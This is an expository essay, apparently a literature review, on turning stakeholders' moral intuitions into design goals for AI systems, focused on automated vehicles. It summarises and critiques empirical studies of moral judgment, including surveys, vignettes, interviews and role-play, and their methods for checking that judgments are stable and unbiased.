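# Turning stakeholders' moral intuitions into cooperative design goals for AI systems

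## The problem and the method in outline

Value alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to human values. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) interpret this broadly. They count a system as aligned when it contributes to human flourishing, defined as physical health, individual happiness and social well-being. On this reading, alignment covers far more than preventing accidents. Language models that spread misinformation and algorithms that discriminate against part of the population are also misaligned.

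The three philosophers divide the task into value setting, which means deciding which values a system should serve, and value implementation, which means building those values into the system and checking that it realises them. Deciding whether an automated car should protect its passenger more than a pedestrian is value setting, and writing software that brakes and steers accordingly is value implementation. Engineers could program the car flawlessly and most people might still find it unjust. The two tasks affect each other, since a value that nobody can translate into software or a test makes a poor goal, and experience with a working system may lead its designers to reconsider their goals. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 research articles and defined alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous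 agents.

Value setting is hard because stakeholders disagree. A stakeholder is anyone who uses an AI system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. For an automated car, this includes passengers, pedestrians, the manufacturer and the transport ministry. Stakeholders disagree partly because their interests differ. A government has reason to protect pedestrians and cyclists, while a manufacturer has a financial incentive to protect the people who buy its cars. Stakeholders also differ in moral outlook. One person wants AI to serve the common good and good relations between citizens, while another wants it to enlarge individual freedom and protect property.

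Many of these people also hold firm views that they cannot explain. A cyclist may be certain that an automated car wronged her by passing too close, but be unable to name a principle that explains why. Cecchini and his co-authors propose a method that starts from such judgments, tries to improve them, and turns them into explicit goals for designers. It competes with two older approaches.

### Experts or the public

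In the top-down approach, experts settle on a sound moral theory or a list of principles, and designers then apply it. This approach dominated AI ethics until about 2019 and produced many ethical guidelines worldwide. The guidelines agree to a fair extent on fundamentals such as justice, privacy and beneficence.

The main objection is that agreement at this level gives a designer little to work with. Suppose a developer needs more personal data to remove bias from an algorithm. Collecting it would serve fairness but reduce privacy, and the list includes both values without ranking them. McKinlay and colleagues make a related complaint that guidelines too often describe values in non-specific language, so developers have to interpret them and may interpret the same value differently in different contexts. Whoever writes the software then makes the decision that the experts were supposed to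 make.

Cecchini and colleagues add a worry about legitimacy. It is hard to say who counts as an expert in AI ethics, and people may refuse to use a machine if they find that it serves goals foreign to their own, in which case its benefits are lost.

In the bottom-up approach, researchers instead infer values from individual stakeholders' preferences, and a beneficial system is the one that best satisfies them. This appeals to people who care about democratic participation, but adding up the preferences creates problems. If designers follow the majority, a minority loses on the questions where its views are distinctive. Simple aggregation also gives a prejudice as much weight as a carefully considered view. Cecchini and his co-authors want a method that can inform the institutions of a liberal democracy, which is committed to pluralism and human rights. Simple aggregation can violate both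 commitments.

Hybrid approaches combine the two. The three-way division goes back to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009). Two recent hybrids are Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, in which policymakers look for overlap between public attitudes and the major ethical theories, and Value Sensitive Design, an engineering approach that turns stakeholders' values into product requirements. Cecchini and his co-authors accept the general idea of both, but object that neither specifies which of a person's many beliefs researchers should collect or gives much detail on how to screen out the bad ones. They propose collecting moral intuitions and screening them with the tools of experimental psychology.

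They call a method of setting an AI's values reliable to the extent that it leads to beneficial AI, and they acknowledge that only the long-run consequences for society could settle whether it does. Until those consequences are known, the case for starting from intuitions has to rest on what psychologists know about intuitions and on how well the alternatives work.

### What counts as a moral intuition

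Cecchini and colleagues define a moral intuition as a moral judgment with three features. It has moral content, meaning that it represents something or someone as right, wrong, good, bad, obligatory or permissible. It is automatic, so it comes quickly, without effort or choice. It is also strong, in that the person feels considerable confidence in it.

Someone who hears that an automated car ran a red light to get its owner home sooner could respond in several ways. If she immediately thinks, with conviction, that this was wrong, she has a moral intuition. If she shrugs and says "probably not great", her response is quick but too weak to count as an intuition. If she reaches a verdict only after weighing considerations for ten minutes, she has made a reflective judgment. If she says she would hate to ride in such a car, she has reported a preference.

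Moral intuitions are automatic, so more people can take part, including those with no training in ethics, because anyone can react to a morally striking case. Some experiments suggest that ordinary people's judgments track fairly subtle principles, such as the doctrine of double effect (roughly, that harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means), even though the same people cannot state the principle afterwards. The method therefore needs a separate step in which someone finds the reasons behind these judgments and writes them down.

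The strength of an intuition matters because confident moral judgments tend to stay the same over time and across circumstances, while shallow ones drift. A designer who has to commit to a goal for years would rather base it on judgments that last. Researchers can estimate strength by asking participants how right their answer feels or by measuring emotional arousal. Stable judgments can still be wrong, since people can hold bigoted views confidently all their lives. Cecchini and his co-authors concede that even accurately recorded intuitions can be racist or misinformed, which is why they want a filter.

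The argument from moral content is the most ambitious. It draws on the theory of morality as cooperation, which holds that moral judgment evolved to solve problems of living together. If that theory is right, people will tend to favour arrangements that accommodate others when they take a moral point of view, but will compete when they consult their own desires.

Intuitions also vary in how general they are. Some concern a single case, such as the judgment that this car, about to hit ten pedestrians, ought to swerve into a barrier although its one passenger will die. The judgment that ChatGPT ought to refuse requests for help in constructing lethal weapons is more general. Mid-level principles are more general still, for example that the development of AI should promote justice and minimise discrimination. The most general are abstract theoretical principles, such as the principle that the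 rightness of an action depends on its consequences. This principle does not mention AI, but it can support the claim that AI should promote well-being.

Moral judgments at one level of generality can be used to test those at another. The code of ethics of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, forbids discrimination by age. Yet when researchers describe a crash in which a car can save either a child or an old person, many people judge that it should save the child. Either the principle needs an exception or the judgment about the case is a prejudice. General intuitions are more widely shared across cultures, but they are vague and can overgeneralise from typical cases. Intuitions about cases provoke more disagreement but are more informative about how to apply a principle. Cecchini and his co-authors give neither kind priority, unlike the philosopher Michael Huemer, who holds that general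 moral intuitions are less prone to bias.

### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

This approach assumes that people answer differently when asked what is right than when asked what they want. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). Between June and November 2015, the researchers ran six online surveys of United States residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The central dilemma involved a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

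In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents then rated how a car ought to behave on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85. In a second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives at stake.

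A third group, of 259 people, considered several versions of the dilemma, including one with a family member beside them in the car. Even in that version, the average rating of the sacrifice as moral stayed above the midpoint of the scale. But when they estimated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median out of 100 was 50 for the car that protects its passengers and 19 for the car that minimises casualties. A fourth group, of 267, divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

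This is a social dilemma, in which everybody would like everybody else to do the right thing. The usual remedy is a law, but respondents did not want one. Average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario of the fifth survey. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law intended to save lives might cause more deaths than it prevents, because it could delay the adoption of cars that are safer overall.

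A designer who inferred people's values from what they intend to buy would build the passenger-protecting car, while a designer who asked the same people what is moral would build the other one. An instruction to follow the public's views therefore needs to specify which views. The surveys show only what difference moral content makes, since they do not separate quick judgments from considered ones. The researchers also acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers may not resemble the American public, that the scenarios left out all uncertainty about who would die, and that opinion may shift because the public debate is just beginning.

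Later work has challenged the result in two ways. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, suspected that the gap arose because the dilemma casts the reader as a passenger and never as a pedestrian. They had 300 people divide a budget of £50,000 between a car that swerves, killing its passenger, and a car that stays on course, killing ten pedestrians. Participants who imagined themselves as the passenger put about £10,000 more on the car that stays on course. Participants who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £30,000 more on the car that swerves. The researchers repeated the study with another 300 people and found the same pattern.

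Martin and colleagues conclude that seeing the full situation brings people's purchases into line with their moral judgments, but the reason is open to doubt. They describe the odds of being passenger or pedestrian as even, so that self-interest cancels out, but their scenario gives no odds. A reader who assumes she is equally likely to be any of the eleven people has a ten-in-eleven chance of standing in the road, so choosing the car that swerves is also in her self-interest.

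Another comparison in the same experiment more directly tests the difference between moral judgment and preference. Among participants who saw only the passenger's side, some read about themselves as the passenger and others about a stranger named Sam. This made no significant difference to how moral they found each car, but it reversed which car they spent more on. They put £10,640 more on the car that swerves when Sam was the passenger, but £10,040 less on it when they were the passenger themselves.

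Moral judgments are not always so steady. In a further experiment, the researchers placed a family member next to the participant, and among people who saw only the passenger's side, even the moral ratings shifted towards protecting the passengers. Moral judgment therefore seems less partial than preference, though still somewhat partial. This claim is weaker than the intuitionist argument would ideally have, but it is still a reason to prefer moral judgments as raw material.

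The other doubt is whether the dilemma matters much in practice. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 1,032 Korean respondents choose between automated cars that differed in whom they protect, who is liable after an accident, how often accidents happen, whether the algorithm is personalised, and price. Whether the car protected its driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on acceptance overall, but a lower accident rate and placing liability on manufacturers or software developers both mattered a good deal. Male, urban and lower-income respondents were still more inclined to prefer cars that protect the driver.

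If buyers weigh whole cars in this way, an unpopular ethical setting will probably reduce sales less than feared, and there is somewhat less reason to worry that people will opt out of AI whose values they reject. But a choice experiment measures what people would accept as customers, not what they think a car ought to do, and value setting requires knowing the latter.

### Three steps and an unfinished fourth

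The procedure that Cecchini and colleagues propose has three steps. In the first, researchers collect moral intuitions through well-designed experiments and filter them with techniques that reduce known biases. Participants should judge under the best conditions an experimenter can arrange, with clear information and as little influence from prejudice as possible, so the result is explicitly not meant to be a neutral record of public opinion. This commits the researchers to some values, because they cannot call a judgment biased without a standard of rationality and of equal respect. Cecchini and colleagues accept this and take their standards from scientific practice and liberal democracy.

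In the next step, justification, ethicists explain the reasons behind the surviving intuitions, with help from moral psychologists, and invite others to criticize them. This produces a small set of what the three philosophers call cooperative models, which are explicit accounts of how an AI system and the people around it should treat one another for mutual benefit.

There are two contrasting visions of automated driving. In one, automated vehicles are mainly public transport that reduces the environmental burden of traffic and lets people travel independently whatever their income. In the other, they are mainly private cars, and each person's freedom of movement matters most. Both visions describe a way of sharing the roads that benefits people generally, but they would lead to different vehicles and quite possibly different streets.

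The last step is political deliberation. Cecchini and his co-authors do not expect argument to eliminate every conflict between models. They leave the trade-off between two models that both rest on unbiased judgments and good reasons to democratic politics, which may settle it differently in different places.

The paper says little about how the political step should work and leaves value implementation to future research. Its one suggestion about implementation is that engineers might give artificial agents functional equivalents of the psychological processes behind intuition, such as moral emotions or mental shortcuts. This would be demanding and perhaps unnecessary. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need anything resembling sympathy to leave cyclists enough room if its specification sets a minimum distance.

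*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) still lists the step from a model of moral judgment to algorithms for automated vehicles as a direction for further research. Turning a cooperative model into design requirements (testable statements of what a system must do or be) therefore draws on other work, chiefly in Value Sensitive Design.

The 2026 study also gives an example of how the procedure can go wrong at the start. Professional ethicists judged short scenes of everyday driving on a ten-point scale of moral acceptability. Those who read the scenes rated drivers who broke a traffic rule higher than drivers who obeyed it (5.17 against 3.79). Those who watched the same scenes as video clips rated the rule-breakers lower (3.28 against 4.94). Anyone who had used only text would have brought a wrong, or at least very fragile, conclusion about traffic rules into every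 later stage.

The table sets out the whole procedure, with collecting and filtering as separate steps and with the translation into requirements added at the end.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect judgments | Cases and questions for a range of stakeholders | Quick, confident moral judgments | The format decides the answer, as when text and video produce opposite verdicts |
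| Filter them | The judgments as collected | Judgments that survive checks for bias and instability | Researchers treat disagreement with their own values as bias |
| Justify them | The filtered judgments | Judgments with reasons that other people can examine and contest | The stated reason sounds good but had no part in the judgment |
| Write cooperative models | Judgments and their reasons | Explicit accounts of how the system and people should treat one another | The model is so general that it rules nothing out |
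| Deliberate politically | Well-founded models that conflict | A legitimate choice or trade-off | A majority overrides a minority, or nobody has a procedure for deciding |
| Translate into requirements | The chosen model | Statements specific enough to test | Developers fill in vague values with their own interpretation |

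## Collecting moral judgments: whom to ask, about which cases, and how

Collecting moral judgments (researchers call this elicitation) about an AI system requires deciding whom to ask, which situations to ask about and how to record the answers. A survey that asks car buyers about fatal crashes and a long conversation with a truck driver about her job are both research on the ethics of automated driving, but they will probably produce very different lists of what matters.

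### Whom to ask

Users are usually the easiest people to reach. But an automated car also affects pedestrians, cyclists and people who drive for a living, many of whom will never ride in one. Value Sensitive Design uses the term "indirect stakeholders" for people who are affected by a system but do not interact with it.

For technology in public use, this category is very large. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, ask whether this makes everybody a stakeholder, and report the criticism that such a broad category can neglect people who are already marginalised. A sighted commuter on foot and a blind man are both pedestrians, but a car that signals its next move only with lights is a much bigger problem for the blind man. A random sample of pedestrians would contain few blind people, so researchers who want their views have to seek them out.

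Researchers may also find the right people and then not listen to them. Ajmani and her co-authors cite a review of participatory AI projects which found that many research teams had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Any method that collects judgments and then filters them runs this risk.

Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and justice conflicts in the age of connected and automated vehicles*, interviewed 30 people in and around Brisbane, Australia, of whom 18 described themselves mainly as car drivers and 12 mainly as pedestrians. Both groups broadly supported automated vehicles, but many participants, especially pedestrians, worried that the vehicles would make things worse for vulnerable road users, such as people on foot and people with disabilities. Both groups were also concerned about poor access for disabled people and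 inadequate public transport. A questionnaire about whom a car should hit would not have brought out these complaints about how a city organises travel.

Before writing a survey question about the worry, a researcher needs to know that it exists and what people mean by it. Thirty interviews can establish both, though not how many Australians share the worry.

People whose jobs are at stake may disagree with the experts who speak about them. For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers in the United States between December 2019 and March 2020. Earlier researchers had mostly consulted institutions. In a 2018 study, representatives of government, trade unions, technology firms, vehicle manufacturers and other bodies described driving jobs as "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy",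 which suggested that losing them could be good if other work was available.

The drivers rejected this. They talked about the joy of driving and generally considered their work good for themselves and for society. They agreed with the experts that automation would change transport a great deal. The experts had thought retraining would be manageable with a decade or more to prepare, but the drivers were apprehensive about it and wanted employers to be straightforward about the coming changes.

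Drivers are surely the better authority on whether driving is satisfying, but not obviously on whether it is unhealthy. The sample also leans towards people who like the work, because the researchers required at least two years of paid experience and anyone who hated driving may have left by then. Dubljević and his co-authors claim only that policymakers should take drivers' views seriously, without giving drivers the final word.

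They justify interviewing only nine people with a rule of thumb from qualitative research, that six interviews are enough to bring out about 80% of the themes. But the truck drivers and the Uber and Lyft drivers had different concerns, and neither group had six members, so the interviews may not have brought out that share of each group's themes. Only one of the nine was a woman.

Experts are useful for other purposes. Engineers know what a car can detect and how it can respond, which most people don't. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw) reports interviews with 24 Swiss experts about the ethics of programming automated vehicles for collisions. Philosophers can usually say which moral theory they favour, so researchers can check whether the theory affects their judgments about cases. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 274 people with at least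 a master's degree in philosophy, partly for this reason. Two thirds of them were men and most were North American. Their answers shouldn't be read as public opinion, and it is disputed whether philosophers' moral judgments are more reliable than other people's.

A large general sample is the right way to estimate what a population thinks. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 people who resembled the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. But a sample of that size probably includes only a few truck drivers, and their answers would barely affect the average. It therefore makes sense to interview the most affected groups about their concerns first, and then survey a large sample about those concerns. Researchers can include extra members of small groups in the survey and report their answers separately.

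### Emergencies or everyday driving

For years, research on the ethics of automated cars was mostly about fatal accidents. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw an automated car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The possible victims differed in number, age, gender, social status and several other respects.

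The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, far more than any laboratory study. On average, visitors preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old. But the visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and well educated, so even this large sample does not represent the populations of their countries.

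In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) criticise the design for, among other things, combining the victims' characteristics at random. They think this makes it hard to tell how each characteristic influenced people's choices. That seems mistaken for average effects, because random combination allows researchers to separate the average effect of age from that of, say, gender.

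Their objection that the choices come without reasons is stronger. Someone who spares a child may think that children are less able to get out of the way, or that everybody deserves a fair share of years and the child has had fewer. A designer needs to know which, because only the first reason also applies to an adult on crutches.

Participants in the Moral Machine could not add considerations of their own and had to choose between two bad outcomes. Gros and colleagues suspect that this pushed people into picking the less bad option on grounds they didn't really endorse. In their own experiment, people rated considerations instead of choosing victims, and social status came last, compared with fifth in the Moral Machine. The difference might be due to the format or to the sample, which consisted of students and staff at a European campus.

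A more basic objection is that drivers rarely face such choices. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that drivers constantly make smaller moral decisions as they approach intersections, change lanes and merge. These decisions help determine whether an emergency arises. A car that slows down near a school will seldom have to choose which of two children to hit. Dilemmas about victims also leave out who is driving and why, though it may matter whether a speeding car is carrying an injured person to hospital or robbers away from the police.

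Emergencies are still useful test cases because they are simple, easy to repeat, and force people to weigh one life against another, which everyday cases let them avoid. It is unclear whether judgments about emergencies carry over to the rest of driving.

Gros and colleagues tested this with 100 participants aged 18 to 34. They first listed considerations, most of them adapted from medical ethics, such as physical harm, the legality of the car's action and damage to the car. They then wrote pairs of scenarios, each with one emergency in which serious harm was likely and one case of ordinary driving. In one emergency, an empty car with defective brakes approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking. Participants rated how relevant each consideration was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and explained their answers.

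Physical harm was the most relevant consideration in both kinds of scenario, but its average was lower in ordinary driving (3.91) than in emergencies (4.61). Psychological harm was also lower, at 2.81 compared with 3.69. Legality rose from 2.42 in emergencies to 3.07 in ordinary driving, and avoiding damage to the car rose from 2.01 to 3.80, almost level with physical harm. Someone who studied only emergencies would have concluded that people care little about traffic law or damage to the car, which would be a poor basis for programming a car that spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic.

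If a person rates both safety and punctuality as relevant, the ratings don't show how much risk she would accept to arrive ten minutes earlier. They also make some considerations look more important than they usually are. When several scenarios bore on a consideration, the researchers kept only its highest average rating, because they wanted to know whether it was ever relevant.

Letting participants add considerations proved worthwhile. They split almost evenly on whether the original list was complete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes damage to property and animals. Neither has an obvious counterpart in medical ethics.

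### Agent, deed and consequences

Researchers often use vignettes, short written cases whose details they vary systematically, to learn how people combine separate considerations into one verdict. Ratings of each consideration on its own do not show this. If two groups read the same story except that a driver stops at a sign in one version and ignores it in the other, the difference between their average ratings measures the effect of ignoring the sign.

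Pflanzer and colleagues use vignettes to test the agent-deed-consequences (ADC) model, in which people judge an action by evaluating the character and intentions of the person who acts, the action itself, and its consequences. In moral philosophy, these correspond to virtue ethics, which emphasises character; deontology, which emphasises duties and rules; and consequentialism, which emphasises outcomes. The model describes how people judge, whether or not they judge correctly.

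The verdict is easy to predict when all three evaluations agree. An observant ambulance driver who drives carefully and gets a burned patient to hospital in time has acted acceptably, and a terrorist who drives into a crowd and kills people has not. Prediction is harder when the evaluations conflict. In one of the researchers' examples, a drug dealer with illegal goods in his car drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital, but the child dies. Predicting the verdict in such a case requires knowing how much each evaluation counts and whether its effect depends on the others.

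The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The agent, the deed and the consequences could each be good or bad, so every story had eight versions. In the intersection story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school when a traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or accelerates to beat the red light. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident.

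In the other story, a man drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. Depending on the version, he feels compassion or resentment towards a stray dog, obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and delivers the cat safely or causes an accident. Each philosopher read one randomly chosen version of each story. They rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, both to them personally and to society, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

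In the combined data from both stories, the deed had the largest effect, followed by the agent and then the consequences. Good deeds raised the average rating by 2.73 points, and good consequences by 1.08.

The researchers also expected philosophers' theoretical leanings to affect their judgments, with consequentialists, for instance, giving more weight to outcomes. They found no such effect and suggest that philosophers of all persuasions share the same basic intuitions about traffic. Shared intuitions would help designers base a car's behaviour on common ground, but the evidence for them is weak. An algorithm sorted the philosophers into three groups by their answers to a questionnaire. The group labelled virtue ethicists, 58% of the sample, scored almost as high on concern for consequences (5.93 out of 7) as on concern for character (6.02), so its members seem to have broad moral concerns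 rather than a distinctly virtue-ethical outlook. Only 37 participants were in the deontological group, which leaves fewer than five for each version of a story, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between schools.

The study is more informative about how the components combine. These are the average ratings for each combination of agent and deed in the researchers' re-analysis of the intersection story:

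| | Bad deed | Good deed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agent | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Good agent | 4.59 | 7.77 |

If agent and deed had separate effects, one could simply add them up. Starting from a bad agent who does a bad deed (2.87), a good deed adds 1.80 points and a good agent adds 1.72. A good agent who does a good deed should then score

2.87 + 1.80 + 1.72 = 6.39.

The actual average was 7.77, or 1.38 points higher. Stopping at the light raised the abusive parent's rating by 1.80 points and the caring parent's by 3.18. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Agent and consequences interacted similarly. A good outcome raised a bad agent's rating by 0.76 points and a good agent's by 2.08.

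If this is right, a formula that awards fixed points for character, conduct and results will underrate cases in which everything is good. The interaction between agent and deed was statistically significant but explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. It could also be partly a product of the scale. The lowest possible rating is 1, so philosophers who wanted to give the abusive parent who speeds up a harsher rating had little room to do so. If that driver's average rating had been around 1.5 instead of 2.87, the simple sum would have predicted the observed 7.77 almost exactly.

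The story with the cat has a bigger problem. A statistical model containing all three components and the philosophers' leanings explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the intersection story, but only about 8% for the cat story, which is about what a model with that many terms would explain by chance. The researchers concluded that the cat story had probably failed to convey the differences they intended, so they dropped it and repeated the analysis on the intersection story alone. The interaction between agent and deed was significant only in this second analysis.

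The researchers call the re-analysis exploratory, and a badly written story is a plausible explanation, since readers may not have thought that a man's feelings about a stray dog had much to do with his driving. But the researchers wrote two stories so that they could claim their findings hold across different situations, and they can no longer claim this after setting one story aside because of its results. So far, only the story about a parent at a traffic light supports the interaction.

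The vignettes also differ from automated driving. All the drivers were human, and it is unclear what would count as a car's character. The purpose of the trip might, as in the contrast between the injured passenger and the robbers. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest representing each component as a number in a vehicle's software, but their data cannot show that people would judge the software as they judge a parent.

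The stories also included the outcome. A car has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, so it can act only on risks. People tend to judge a driver more harshly when a risky manoeuvre ends in a crash than when it happens to go well, a pattern philosophers discuss as moral luck. This may explain some of the effect of consequences in the study. A better vignette would give the risk of speeding up, for example a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, and leave out the outcome.

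Finally, the philosophers did not report how confident they were, so a rating of 3 out of 10 might reflect a firm intuition or a weak one. A question about confidence after each vignette would have helped to distinguish the two.

### Ratings of a hundred uses of AI

Vignettes vary a few details within one situation. Eriksson and colleagues instead asked about 100 different ways to use or treat AI, from improving the style of personal messages to deciding criminal sentences. Each of the 589 participants saw 12. For each one, they ticked which of five descriptions applied: it is risky, it creates benefit to someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7.

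Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy had the highest average acceptability (6.01), and letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons had the lowest (1.31). The researchers then predicted each use's average acceptability from the five descriptions, using a model fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses. Predictions from risk and benefit alone accounted for only 69.6%, so a cost-benefit analysis would miss part of what people object to.

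Different descriptions mattered for personal and organisational uses. Benefit was a strong predictor for personal uses, such as relationships and self-improvement, but was not significant for organisational ones. Reduced accountability was significant only for organisational uses. People seem to care more about having someone answer for a decision when an employer or a court makes it than when the decision is private.

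The 91.4% figure overstates how well anyone can predict moral judgments, because it describes average ratings, which hide individual disagreement. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses. The rest reflects noise and differences between people, and a designer who has to deal with objections from actual people can't average it away.

Causation might also run the other way. Someone who already dislikes a use of AI may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to express that. To check this, the researchers separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable and gave the two groups' descriptions equal weight. The five descriptions then explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, which is still a good deal but about half the original figure.

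In the same comparison, supporters and opponents agreed fairly well on which uses were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed on which ones created benefit (0.20). For someone setting values for an AI system, this suggests asking the system's opponents what good they think it would do, instead of only reassuring them about its dangers.

A survey of this kind can be an inexpensive way to find the uses of AI that are likely to meet resistance, but it provides much less information about how an accepted system should behave. A person who approves of AI in customer service, for example, has not said whether it may pretend to be human or when it should transfer a caller to a member of staff.

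### Interviews, role-play and virtual reality

In all of these studies except the interviews, researchers decided in advance what to ask, and even the participants in the study by Gros and colleagues started from a ready-made list. An interview leaves more of that choice to the participant. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the preprint of the study of professional drivers, justifies its use of interviews by calling surveys superficial and prone to bias.

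The researchers told the drivers only that the interview was about moral judgments while driving. Interviewers first asked each driver to recall a split-second decision that had prevented something bad, which is a good way to collect quick judgments that people have actually made. They then followed a script of open questions, but could depart from it when a driver raised something interesting. Interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes. One researcher sorted the answers into themes and another checked the sorting.

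All nine drivers brought up safety. Truck drivers worried about how automated vehicles would make decisions in bad weather. They mentioned weather seven times, while the Uber and Lyft drivers mentioned it once. The Uber and Lyft drivers talked more about conversation, human intuition and human knowledge, which they thought society would lose. Some truck drivers believed they could adapt to automation, while others considered it so risky that introducing more of it would be morally wrong.

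This last view would be hard to express in response to a vignette about how an automated truck should merge, because in the vignette the truck is already on the road. Interviews allow people to reject the question, which is probably their greatest strength. They are much weaker at showing what drives a judgment. A trucker who objects to automation may be thinking of ice on the road or of his mortgage, and he may not know which matters more to him. An experimenter could vary the weather and the number of jobs at stake separately, while an interviewer has to rely on what the driver says.

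Role-play is an attempt to avoid this dependence on what people say about themselves. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, argue that people often cannot state their values until a situation forces them to act. They had ten people, in two groups, play a game about digital privacy. The players acted as themselves, and a researcher told the story and played the other characters. In one of eight scenes, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account. The players can help properly, help hastily or refuse, and they don't know that he has information they need.

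Players kept a diary of their decisions and reasons, and afterwards discussed how the game compared with their own lives. The researchers organised this material into tables, with their own notes, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o together with background on anthropology and the game. The model wrote a moral profile of each player, describing in prose how that person dealt with the dilemmas.

The profiles revealed details that a questionnaire would probably have missed. One player knew that sharing an email address was risky but gave in to urgency and group pressure, and later said "I shouldn't have done it". Another refused to report a scam to the police because of past institutional neglect. Some players who had described themselves as cautious took risks during the game and noticed the discrepancy only afterwards.

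A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a code on a flyer to get a discount at a café. Using the profiles, the model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. A version without the anthropological material and instructions predicted 68% correctly, and a version with only the tables predicted 51%, which is about chance.

These percentages are based on 100 answers, ten from each of ten players. The researchers did not compare the model with simpler methods. If nearly everyone refused to enter card details on an unfamiliar website, for example, a program that always predicted the most common answer would do well on that question without using any information about the individual. The profiles were also less useful for one player who claimed more expertise than he or she had shown, and the model predicted only six of that player's ten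 answers.

Another problem would remain even in a larger study, because the questions were about what players would do, not what they thought was right. The player who regretted sharing an email address did one thing but thought another was right, so a model that perfectly predicted this player's behaviour would repeat what the player considers a lapse. The regret is more useful than the prediction for deciding what values an AI system should have. The diaries and discussions recorded it, but the test did not measure whether the profiles had captured it.

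Group play also makes it harder to tell whose judgment the researchers have collected, because players persuaded one another, deferred to confident members and consulted ChatGPT, which the game allowed. De Ninno and his co-authors consider this realistic, since people form moral views together. But a researcher who wants quick, independent judgments would have to ask each player privately before the discussion begins.

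Virtual reality can put a person into the scene without needing a group. In one virtual reality study cited by Gros and colleagues, 62% of participants chose to save a person who was kneeling and so looked more vulnerable. A simulator can show distance and speed as a driver would see them and record what people do when they have little time to think. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest having participants either drive themselves or ride as passengers in a car with particular ethical settings, then asking how they judge the car's behaviour and how much they trust it.

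The two set-ups would answer different questions. A participant at the wheel shows what she does under pressure, and earlier research suggests that people act in a more utilitarian way in virtual reality than their answers to written dilemmas would predict. A passenger can judge what someone else has done. Pflanzer and colleagues made their philosophers onlookers because other road users, regulators and the public will judge automated cars from the outside. A simulator could recreate that position too, by having participants stand at a virtual kerb while the car approaches.

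## Checking whether the judgments are stable and unbiased

A cyclist who says an automated car passed her too closely may be expressing a firm moral view. She may also have misread the distance in the question, been in a bad mood, or disliked the kind of person in the car. Researchers need to find out which before basing a design goal on her answer. The table lists the main problems they look for, with an example and the usual check or remedy for each.

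| Fault | Example in a driving study | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A participant thinks the pedestrian had a green light | Ask her to restate the key facts or confirm her choice |
| Carelessness | He clicks through without reading | Include a question that only an inattentive person gets wrong |
| Passing mood or whim | She approves on Monday and disapproves on Friday | Repeat the case some days later |
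| Framing | "Nine survive" gets more approval than "one dies" | Reword the case, or warn participants that wording matters |
| Overconfidence | He is certain about a case that divides thoughtful people | Ask for a confidence rating, or ask him to consider the opposite answer |
| Hindsight | She thinks overtaking was reckless because it ended in a crash | State the risk and describe how else it could have ended |
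| Prejudice | He judges the same driving more harshly if the driver is an immigrant | Vary the driver's group, or try to weaken the stereotype |

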